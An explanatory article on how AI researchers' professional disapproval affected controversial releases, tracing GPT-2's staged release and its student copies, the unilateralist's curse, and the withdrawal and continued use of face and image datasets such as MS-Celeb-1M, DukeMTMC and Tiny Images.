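# How AI researchers have used reputation to sanction controversial model and dataset releases

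## How professional disapproval could stop a release, or only move it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) publish much of what they build, including models, training data, public demonstrations and papers on their methods. Unlike doctors and lawyers, they answer to no licensing body that can end their careers, and they seldom need permission to put a model online. Colleagues who think a release is irresponsible can still criticise it in public, sign a letter of censure or decline to work with the person responsible.

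Professional disapproval is an informal reputational sanction, a penalty that peers impose through lost esteem, without legal force. Since 2019 researchers have directed such sanctions at language models, image datasets, a paper on predicting crime from faces, and image models that depict real people. There are two competing accounts of their effect. The first is deterrence, in which researchers depend so much on each other's good opinion that the prospect of losing it prevents some releases or makes them safer. The second is displacement, in which the same or an equivalent release comes from another person, on another site or in a less visible form.

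### What a developer can take back

A release makes a model, its weights, a demonstration or a dataset available to people outside the group that made it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) treats weights, training data, code, interfaces and documentation as separate components, and a developer can publish some and withhold the rest.

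A demonstration usually runs on the developer's own computers. Visitors send requests and get answers but never hold the model, so the developer can watch for misuse, block a user or switch the service off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls such releases irreversible, because downloaders can copy the model, pass it on or fine-tune it (train it further on new data to change what it does) where the original developer cannot see. Leaks are irreversible too, and *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that a developer whose weights have leaked cannot shut down the systems that others build on them.

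Deleting a dataset or a model's weights does not remove the copies people have already downloaded, and someone can re-upload one. A journal can retract a paper, but its readers will still know the method.

Some developers try a middle course called gating, which lets people download a model only after they request access or agree to conditions. Meta's first Llama language model shows how this can fail. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Meta offered the weights on February 24, 2023, to approved researchers and officials who applied. Copies spread anyway, and Meta at first tried to have them taken down. On July 18, it released Llama 2 with weights that anyone could download.

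People who download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 upfront, not including servers. A very large model can therefore be impossible to recall but still too expensive to run for most people who might misuse it. This gives objectors time to respond that they don't have when a small model is released.

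### Four channels

A court can issue an order, a licensor can sue over a breach, and a hosting site can delete a file under its terms of service. Researchers who disapprove of a release have none of these powers, but they often press a platform or publisher to use its own.

Professional disapproval can also push a platform to write rules. Hugging Face, the largest general-purpose site for sharing models, began with no public terms of service or content policy, and its first terms, dated May 31, 2021, had very little on moderation. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) traces its broader and more detailed rules to the controversy over GPT-4chan, a language model whose release drew a letter of censure in 2022.

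Public criticism is the easiest channel for critics to use, and it usually comes before the others. Critics also use it to alert employers, editors and hosts that there is something to look into.

In a takedown, the author or the platform removes a model or dataset from the site that hosts it. This immediately makes it unavailable there, but does not affect copies hosted elsewhere.

Reviewers and editors can refuse to publish a paper. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a precedent from biology in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. After two studies that some thought could help makers of bioweapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for content prone to misuse, though no law required it. It is uncertain how far scientists would support the same treatment for AI work. In *Forbidden Knowledge*, Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) asked 41 academics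 from several disciplines about two statements. Thirty-six agreed that an editor should reject a paper if the researchers had collected its data unethically. Thirty-seven disagreed that an editor should reject a paper because its results clash with societal norms. Objections to an AI release often concern what strangers will do with it, which neither statement covers. A rejected author can also post the paper online, so rejection limits the paper's prestige more than access to it.

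Damage to a researcher's employment is the heaviest sanction and the hardest to trace. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites surveys in which 9 to 25% of academics in the United States, Britain and Canada, and 43% of PhD students, supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who report controversial findings. These attitudes across academia suggest that the threat is believable, though AI researchers may judge a risky release quite differently from an unwelcome finding.

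### The case for deterrence

Researchers need their peers to cite their work, review it fairly, recommend them for posts and send them invitations. Those with careers ahead of them therefore have reason to avoid offending their peers, even if they have never been sanctioned. In interviews by Kempner and colleagues in 2002 and 2003, researchers cited the anticipation of sanction more often than any other constraint. They had learned where the limits lay from cautionary tales about colleagues whose careers had suffered, including local stories that never reached the press. If the same is true in AI, one well-known censure could deter many people who only hear about it.

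Two details weaken the parallel. Only one of the 41 interviewees was a computer scientist. The interviewees also didn't much mind controversy among themselves, and by the researchers' account thrived on it, but they dreaded fights with public officials or the public, which threatened their funding. This suggests that criticism from colleagues may deter little until it spreads beyond them.

Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed scientists after politicians and a lobbying group attacked a list of federally funded American health studies, mostly on sexual behaviour and drug use. The funder defended the studies and withdrew no money. Of 162 scientists on the lists, 82 responded. About half said they now removed "red flag" words from their grant applications, 7% had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, and 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them. Four had changed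 jobs, including one who left academic research. Some were proud to have been attacked but still censored themselves.

The threat stopped some work even though nobody lost a grant. But the most common response was to continue the work and describe it more blandly, which would count as displacement into a less visible form. The attackers were also politicians with influence over budgets, who could make a stronger threat than most AI researchers can make to each other.

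The desire for esteem can also encourage a release, because a striking one can bring its author more admirers than critics. Bostrom and colleagues observe that scientists win honours and prizes for originality and for being first.

### What researchers say about release

Disapproval can deter a risky release only if many researchers share it and the would-be releaser expects it. The most direct evidence is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. In the survey, 59% of respondents, including 74% of women and 53% of men, agreed that it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways. On average, respondents guessed that 57% of their colleagues would agree. Researchers therefore had a fairly accurate idea of the disapproval they would face, and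 also knew that a large minority did not share it. Only 41% wanted governments to regulate the development and deployment of such systems.

Concern about misuse did not always lead researchers to act against it. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) surveyed NLP professionals between April and June 2022 about dual use, by which they mean the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. Of the 256 people who took part, 48 completed the questionnaire. About 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research and 46% thought about it often or always, but the largest group (31.8%) took no steps to prevent misuse. Respondents considered dual use mostly while choosing ideas and writing up, and less after submitting a paper, which is about when a release happens. The percentages are rough because they come from 48 volunteers, nearly all from Europe and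 North America.

The newest large survey is much bigger but less relevant here. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from researchers who had published AI papers, gathered in June and July 2024 at a response rate of 7.6%. Asked for their single biggest worry, respondents most often named malicious use (10.6%) and misuse (9.9%). Most (87%) thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. A researcher can worry about misuse without thinking that a colleague deserves censure for publishing weights, so the 2022 figure of 59% remains the better guide to release norms, despite its age.

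*Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier summary of the same 2024 survey by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports a sense of technological inevitability among AI researchers. Researchers who are convinced that an equivalent model will appear next month have little reason to give up the credit for releasing theirs now.

### The case for displacement

Disapproval most affects people who care what the profession thinks of them. It may not matter to an anonymous hobbyist, a company with its own customers, or a provocateur who enjoys the attention. If one release is enough to make a capability available to everyone, whether that happens depends on these people.

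Bostrom and colleagues gave the general form of this problem a name, the unilateralist's curse. Suppose *N* agents can each take some step that affects everybody, and each will take it only if they judge it good for the common interest. The step is in fact harmful, but each agent's estimate contains some random error, so each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that a given agent holds back is 1 − *p*. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which makes the chance that at least one goes ahead

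1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The chance of this mistake rises towards certainty as *N* grows, even though nobody is selfish or biased. In one of their examples, the harm is as large as the typical error in judging it, and four agents are enough to raise that chance to about half.

When groups differ in caution, the formula multiplies each group's own chance of holding back. Suppose twenty groups could release a model. Fifteen are cautious, each with a 10% chance of releasing it, and five are bold, each with a 30% chance. The chance that nobody releases it is 0.9^15 × 0.7^5, or about 3.5%, so the chance of at least one release is about 97%. Now suppose professional pressure cuts each cautious group's chance to 1% but doesn't affect the bold groups.

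| Situation | Chance of at least one release | Expected number of groups releasing |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 97% | 3.0 |
| Fifteen cautious groups fall to 1%, five bold groups stay at 30% | 86% | 1.65 |
| Fifteen cautious groups never release, five bold groups stay at 30% | 83% | 1.5 |
| All twenty groups fall to 1% | 18% | 0.2 |

Pressure that almost completely changes the behaviour of three quarters of the field lowers the chance of any release by only eleven percentage points, though it nearly halves the expected number of releases. That reduction in number has some value when each release does separate damage, as with datasets that expose different people, but much less when every later user can use the first copy.

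The multiplication assumes that the groups decide independently, but real groups read the same papers and watch each other. If all twenty responded so closely to the same signals that the bold groups moved together and the cautious ones released only when the bold ones did, the chance of any release would be 30%. Sanctions also link the groups' decisions, because other groups see what happened to the one that colleagues censured. A release that goes unpunished may persuade them that there is nothing left to protect.

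To restrain unilateral action, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which an agent who could act alone becomes less willing to do so, for instance by deferring to existing institutions or to a majority vote. They cite the American microbiologists who agreed in mid-1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975. Many more people can release an AI model or dataset than could do that research, and some of them belong to no profession that could ask them to wait.

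A serious objection to the principle itself is that much recognised progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Its proponents concede this, and the essay *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its reply around the concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better. In AI, the harm from mistaken disapproval is fairly concrete. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that open weights let groups without the money to train a leading model study it, test it for weaknesses and adapt it. A norm that stops careless releases can also stop releases that make this work possible.

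### What a delay is worth

Pressure that fails to prevent a release may still delay it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that the value of a delay depends on who has to wait. In his model, each type of actor finds a substitute for the withheld system at a random time, at a constant rate λ per year. Releasing the system now raises an actor's expected capability *t* years later by *q*e^(−λ*t*), where *q* is the system's usefulness to that actor. His baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. One year after an immediate release, the expected gain is therefore about 39% of *q* for the attackers and 50% for the defenders, since they might have found a substitute by then anyway. An opportunist with almost no other way to get the capability gains nearly all of *q*.

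Delay therefore works best against people with few resources, but it can also hurt defenders who have few. It protects people only if defenders put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The rates are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

When competitors publish their models, one laboratory's restraint now delays access to comparable systems by months at most, and that delay seems to be shrinking. OpenAI published the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 264 days after announcing it in 2019. According to AI Security Institute figures that Commey reports, leading open-weight systems by July 2026 performed about as well as closed systems released four to seven months earlier.

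### Four outcomes, and the releases that nobody sees

After objections to a release, the author or host may withdraw it, or the author may abandon a plan to publish. The release may be delayed, or go ahead in a safer form, with gating, better documentation or a staged release, in which smaller or restricted versions come out before stronger ones. Or it may move to another site. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people, users re-uploaded them to Hugging Face. One episode can have several of these outcomes, so a takedown doesn't show that a release has been stopped until someone has checked for copies. A withdrawal that follows objections may also have another cause, such as fear of a lawsuit or a model that works badly.

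Deterrence is even harder to observe. Public controversies begin with a release or announcement, so any collection of them leaves out researchers who considered the likely reaction and dropped the idea, which makes disapproval look weaker than it is. Kempner and colleagues faced the same problem in other sciences and dealt with it by asking people what they had decided not to do. Kaffee and colleagues found limited evidence of such decisions in AI, where 22.7% of their respondents tried to limit misuse mainly by choosing tasks they thought less prone to it.

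Refusals to publish also leave few public traces, and researchers seem content with that. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,385 reviewers, authors and other participants in peer review. Over 80% supported releasing the reviews of accepted papers, but only 27.1% supported releasing rejected manuscripts.

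## GPT-2 in 2019: a withheld model and two attempts to copy it

On February 14, 2019, the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a written prompt for several coherent paragraphs. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. AI researchers usually published such models in full, but OpenAI published only a paper, some code and the smallest version. It withheld the larger versions, the training code and the dataset.

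The announcement, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists the uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called withholding the model an experiment and wasn't sure it was the right decision. It knew other researchers could copy the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and gain time for discussion.

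OpenAI's staff also wanted to set an example. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers and others in the field, quotes a senior employee who thought publication habits had to start changing early, or the field would not be ready when it mattered. Staff were also in some hurry to frame the subject before others did. In January, Google researchers had named long, realistic articles as a possible use of a similar model.

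OpenAI did not at first promise to publish the rest. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second model.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August 20 | 774 million | 50% |
| November 5 | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI originally gave the sizes of the three smaller GPT-2 models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. Between stages of the release, it let research groups at four institutions study the larger models under agreements not to share them.

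### The objections to withholding

Most of the professional criticism was of OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate publicity. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear and of obstructing reproducibility. Mark Riedl called the decision a "win-win-win" for OpenAI, which had good work to show, could make it look more important by withholding it, and got to talk about saving the world.

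The accusation that OpenAI was seeking publicity was hard to dispel because a laboratory that calls its model dangerous is also claiming to have made something new. GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of an existing design, and Shevlane found that academics already thought industry laboratories took too much credit. OpenAI had also briefed journalists in advance, which annoyed researchers who had not seen the model. Some feared that alarming news stories would damage public trust in the field.

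The interviews aren't enough to determine whether the charge was fair. Staff admitted they wanted to draw attention to the question of publication norms, but OpenAI was also raising capital at the time. People still draw comparisons with GPT-2. In 2026, an opinion piece in RubicOnline cited it to cast doubt on Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview.

The complaint that withholding the model harmed science was stronger. Rowan Zellers, a researcher at the University of Washington, thought it was more dangerous to keep the model from researchers, because they needed it to develop defences. OpenAI had offered his group only limited access to a demonstration of a smaller version. The group responded by building Grover, a similar model that wrote fake news, and a tool to detect its output.

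Howard saw merit on both sides. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw is expected to help people prepare before publishing the details, and he did not want AI to have a weaker norm. But he estimated that copying GPT-2 would take about $50,000 of computing over a month, perhaps twice that with trial and error, or about $20,000 over ten months for someone who bought the hardware. A government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford this, while small groups that might build defences could not. He did not reach a verdict. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research could progress sustainably only if developers considered how people might misuse what they released.

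### Connor Leahy's copy

On June 6, 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had copied the largest GPT-2. In a technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he said he would release it on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. The project had taken him about 200 hours and €600 to €800. Google had provided most of the computing free through a research programme, and Leahy later valued the free computing at about $43,000.

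Leahy told Shevlane that he distrusted authority and had assumed OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. The secrecy also made the project more attractive to him, since it was "much cooler to do something scary".

By Leahy's account, most people who responded wanted him to publish. He had also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, its head of policy, and about two of GPT-2's creators. Clark described the possible misuses in more detail than the announcement had, with examples from Russian disinformation. After the call, Leahy was more worried about the harm but still inclined to publish.

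Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. Shlegeris told him that releasing this model would probably do little damage, but he worried about the precedent, because developers of much more powerful systems would need time to make them safe, and a norm of caution would make it easier for them to take that time. Leahy, who greatly admired the institute, changed his mind immediately. On June 13 he announced that he would not release the model.

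Neither conversation involved a threat, but reputation mattered to Leahy's decision. He told Shevlane that he didn't want to be the "famous case" of the first person to break a norm of caution. He described the existing norm as "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and thought his plan had supported it.

The copy turned out to be much weaker than he had believed. In an *Addendum* to his announcement, Leahy admitted to several mistakes in his first evaluation, including mixing training data with test data, and gave new scores obtained with OpenAI's help. The scores measure perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a text. If it gives the *N* words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

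(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in twenty would score 20, and lower scores are better.

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He still held it back, partly because he believed its faults were easy to fix and that someone could use it as a shortcut to a better model. But he had already published his code and a model slightly larger than OpenAI's May release. Persuasion therefore prevented the release of one set of weights but left the rest of his work online.

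### OpenGPT-2

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 on August 22, two days after OpenAI's third release. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, argued that withholding a model could work only if copying it was difficult. It reasoned that if two students with no experience in language modelling could copy GPT-2, others could too, so holding back the students' copy would achieve little. It also cited Grover as evidence that large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

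They adapted Grover's published training code and rebuilt OpenAI's dataset by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They estimated that training one model cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. They trained ten, of which the first was the best, so the whole project used about $500,000 worth of computing, which Google again provided free. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could train a single model for under $10,000.

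Their copy was much closer to the original than Leahy's was. The team reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets, and Shevlane describes the results as generally slightly worse than those of the largest GPT-2 but better than the 774-million-parameter version's.

AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, treats the copy as proof that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. Computing power was an obstacle, though, and both student projects overcame it with Google's help. Google wanted people to train large models on its chips, which competed with Nvidia's. According to Gokaslan, Google's staff were happy to support the project but, after the attention Leahy had attracted, asked the students to release the model quietly. Fear of bad publicity made the release less conspicuous but did not stop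 it.

OpenAI did not talk with the Brown students as it had with Leahy. The students had emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice but received no reply, and they did not tell OpenAI's policy team about their plans. They might have published even after such a conversation, since they believed that release helped defenders. But they had started the project because they wanted to study GPT-2 and could not get access, so OpenAI might have removed one of their motives by giving them the model under an agreement.

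### How long the delay lasted

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had copied GPT-2, but nobody had yet published a full-sized copy. Several developers had chosen to wait. Hugging Face, then a chatbot company, said it would not release a larger model before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 thought the risk was exaggerated but followed OpenAI's policy out of respect for colleagues. Zellers was not worried about Grover either, but he told Shevlane that he had not released its largest version publicly because doing so might "rub people the wrong way". When researchers emailed him, he looked up their names before giving them the model.

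These developers held back because of what their peers might think, even where they disagreed about the danger. A single group ended the arrangement, as might be expected when each group decides independently. In September, the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that gave users more control over the style of the text. Salesforce's researchers argued that voluntary moratoriums by scientists do not work. They had consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that was developing publication guidelines, but the staff made no recommendation, and Salesforce kept its answers to their list of questions confidential. Grover's creators then released their largest model too, pointing out that other large models were already public.

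OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on November 5. It said in its announcement that it had kept to its original plan despite the larger models released since August, but a senior employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

Gokaslan and Cohen's copy appeared 189 days after the first announcement, so anyone could download a model of similar quality for the last 75 of the 264 days that OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that it kept such a model from malicious users for about four to seven months. Some of that delay came from the cost and work of copying the model, and would have happened even if nobody had felt a duty to wait. The delay could not have lasted long in any case, because the price of training was falling. By 2024, a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20 to train, according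 to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

### What OpenAI found about misuse

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. The researchers found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no clear sharing of malicious code and few explicit plans. These people seemed to have little technical knowledge. Discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers attributed the discussion to media coverage of the launch, which gives some support to critics of the publicity.

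OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that GPT-2 could be misused by fine-tuning it to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI became more willing to publish the full model because it scored only slightly higher than the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, a rate the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

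None of this establishes whether withholding the model was necessary. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that forum monitoring would probably miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group, and they expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills and resources. For most of the period, the model OpenAI worried about most was also not publicly available.

### Later use of staged release

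Over the following months, several large companies became more cautious. Nvidia trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model in August 2019 and published the code without the weights. Google withheld a chatbot model in January 2020, citing safety and bias, and Microsoft withheld the weights of a 17-billion-parameter model soon afterwards. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity and that Microsoft was concerned about the risks of generated text. This evidence is second-hand because Shevlane could not interview the people who built these models. He argues that companies could follow a norm of caution more easily than universities because companies review papers before publication and can block them.

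In 2020, OpenAI restricted GPT-3 more tightly than GPT-2 by keeping the model on its own servers and letting users send requests to it. Training GPT-3 took over 100 times as much computing as training GPT-2, so most students could not have copied it even with a sponsor. OpenAI returned to staged release in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and learned of uses it had not anticipated, such as steering image generators.

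OpenAI chose its own partners for the staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report, recommended that outsiders audit models during a staged release. It proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

Stability AI tried a short staged release in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering access to a hosted model before publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

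## Withdrawn image datasets and the papers that went on using them

Several large image datasets drew criticism only after researchers had been downloading them for years, whereas OpenAI still held the full GPT-2 model when critics objected and could decide when to publish it. Three of the datasets, MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC and Tiny Images, disappeared from their official sites in 2019 and 2020. Researchers at Princeton University later counted the papers that continued to use the first two after their removal.

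### Faces from the web and cameras on a campus

Microsoft Research published MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 to help researchers build face recognition systems. It contained about 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people, which Microsoft had collected from the web without asking them. Microsoft also distributed a list of a million names, about 900,000 of them without pictures, so that others could search for more faces. Microsoft described the people as celebrities, and most of those pictured were American and British actors. But Adam Harvey's investigation *Microsoft Celeb* also found 798 people described as journalists. The dataset had 107 images of the cryptologist Bruce Schneier, and the list of names included Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*.

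The DukeMTMC dataset contains footage from eight cameras on Duke University's campus. On one day in March 2014, they recorded about 2,000 people, mostly students walking between classes. Researchers published the footage in 2016 to test software that follows people from one camera to the next. Duke's institutional review board, which checks research on human subjects, had approved filming in a defined indoor space and sharing the data on request, but the team filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website.

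Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace traced who had used both datasets in a project called MegaPixels (later Exposing.ai). They collected papers that cited each dataset, checked that the authors had used it, and mapped the authors' institutions. For DukeMTMC they verified 143 citations from China and 57 from the United States, according to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019). The users included two Chinese military academies and companies that supplied surveillance technology to Chinese police. Harvey's page on the *Duke MTMC Dataset* also lists work by IBM and Microsoft, and work done or supported by the US Department of Homeland Security.

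The Financial Times reported on the findings in April 2019. Duke's review board then investigated, and the university closed the DukeMTMC website on April 25. Microsoft closed the site for its face recognition dataset that spring without an announcement, as Murgia (2019) reported in *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*. Stanford removed a third dataset, Brainwash, which contained footage of customers in a San Francisco café.

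These withdrawals followed bad publicity, but damage to reputation may not have been the deciding factor. Duke's review board had formal authority over the study and found a breach of its terms. Microsoft told the Financial Times that a former employee had run the site and that the company had retired it "because the research challenge is over". Michael Veale of the Alan Turing Institute thought Microsoft's lawyers were more likely worried about European data protection law.

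Carlo Tomasi, the professor responsible for DukeMTMC, apologised in *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter to the student newspaper. He wrote that he had never worked on facial recognition and had believed he was following the board's guidelines. Posters at the entrances to the filming area had told people how to have their data erased, but nobody had requested it.

### Tiny Images

Criticism from other researchers had a more direct effect on Tiny Images, a collection of 79.3 million pictures made at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and New York University. Its makers had copied 53,464 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and used a program to download pictures for each noun from search engines. They had not screened the nouns, so racist and sexist slurs became labels for pictures of people. Prabhu and Birhane (2020) audited the collection and published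 examples in *Large Datasets*.

The makers took Tiny Images down on June 29, 2020, after a journalist told them about the audit. The Register's *MIT apologizes, permanently pulls offline huge dataset* quotes one of them, Antonio Torralba, as saying they had taken it offline to remove the offending images. But a statement on the laboratory's website announced that the withdrawal was permanent. The pictures measured only 32 by 32 pixels, too small to recognise reliably, so even a manual check could not guarantee finding every offending image. The statement asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies.

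Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), explains that the auditors had wanted the makers to remove the offensive categories, not withdraw the whole dataset. They were following the example of ImageNet, another large image dataset, whose team had judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive and planned to remove them.

### What the Princeton researchers counted

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC and Labeled Faces in the Wild, the last of which was still available. They first looked for derivatives so that they could include papers that had used the data indirectly. Derivatives include edited or relabelled versions of a dataset and downloadable models already trained on it.

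In December 2020 they used the search engine Semantic Scholar to find papers that cited each original dataset or one of its more popular derivatives. They found 1,393 papers for DukeMTMC, 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M and 7,732 for Labeled Faces in the Wild. They sampled 20% of each group or 400 papers, whichever was fewer, and spread the sample across years of publication. Peng then read the 946 sampled papers and recorded which version of the data, if any, each used.

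Both withdrawals had happened by mid-2019, so the researchers looked at papers published in 2020.

| Uses in the sampled papers from 2020 | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Derived datasets | 72 | 17 |
| Pre-trained models | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 73 | 54 |

Scaling up from the sample, which was a fifth of the papers, gives estimates of about 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in that year. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers could not find every derivative and Semantic Scholar does not index every paper. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same team had found at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data and appeared after the takedown, some in the proceedings of leading conferences.

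Researchers who used the data in a 2020 paper may have finished their experiments before the withdrawal or never heard about it. The study also has no comparison to show how much researchers would have used the data if it had stayed online, and a count of papers that used it leaves out any researchers who stopped. The figures therefore show that the takedowns didn't end use of the data, but not how much they reduced it.

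### How the data survived

Some of the data survived as plain copies. In June 2019, shortly after Microsoft closed the dataset's site, MS-Celeb-1M reappeared on Academic Torrents, where users download files from each other's computers. By June 10, people had downloaded it 44 times. Imperial College London and a Chinese group, InsightFace, then organised a face recognition competition for October 2019 and offered entrants 25 gigabytes of cropped faces from the dataset. Huawei put up $5,000 in prize money. In November 2019, Microsoft's own researchers published a paper that used MS-Celeb-1M and released a smaller version of it.

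Derived datasets mattered more for DukeMTMC. DukeMTMC-ReID consists of pedestrians cropped from the original footage using position labels that the Duke team had supplied, a step that a program can do with little human effort. It is a benchmark, or standard test, for person re-identification, the task of recognising the same pedestrian in footage from different cameras. It became much more popular than the original and accounted for 63 of the 73 uses in 2020. It remained available after Duke closed its own website.

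Researchers have a practical reason to keep using a benchmark even if they dislike its origins. They show that a new method works by comparing its score with earlier scores on the same test, and they lose those comparisons if they switch. They may also not know where the benchmark came from. Among the sampled papers that used DukeMTMC-ReID, 63 cited only that derived dataset and not the original, which Duke withdrew. Another 29 cited only the original, and 50 cited both.

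A model pre-trained on a withdrawn face dataset can still recognise faces after its developer deletes every image, and other people can use or fine-tune the model without ever having the dataset.

Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub that offered models pre-trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Microsoft had restricted the data to non-commercial research, but only three repositories repeated that restriction. Nine had licences that permitted commercial use, and nine had no licence. The researchers also collected online discussions in which developers said people commonly ignored such restrictions when using pre-trained models, though the researchers called this evidence anecdotal.

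The withdrawals of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC gave later users little guidance. Microsoft never gave an ethical reason for removing MS-Celeb-1M, and Tomasi apologised for DukeMTMC in a newspaper, not on the site that had hosted it. Neither asked people to stop using the data, and the licence terms disappeared when the websites closed. Peng and colleagues found five Reddit posts from people asking where they could still get one of the datasets, and two of the posts mentioned the privacy investigations. The notice for Tiny Images was much clearer, but Peng and colleagues did not count use of that dataset, so their study can't show whether the wording helped.

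A dataset derived from a withdrawn one may lack the fault that led to the withdrawal. The popular CIFAR-10 benchmark is a subset of Tiny Images, but its makers relabelled the pictures, which removed the problem of slurs in the labels. Relabelling did not settle whether anyone had agreed to the use of their pictures.

### A lower count in 2022

Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023), in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, looked for software that still used seven withdrawn datasets. On December 10, 2022, they found four machine learning systems on GitHub that used MS-Celeb-1M. They compared these four with the 21 repositories in the Princeton study and concluded that use of withdrawn datasets was falling.

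The two numbers measure different things. Peng and colleagues identified six types of model that researchers commonly trained on MS-Celeb-1M, followed links from the papers that used each model, and then searched GitHub for the model's name. Chen and colleagues searched GitHub for the dataset's name, found only tools for cleaning it, and then searched Google for the dataset's name with the word "GitHub". That search would miss a repository that named only its model, used the common abbreviation "ms1m" or gave no source for its training data. In a broader survey by Chen and colleagues, only 116 of 263 repositories stated which datasets they used.

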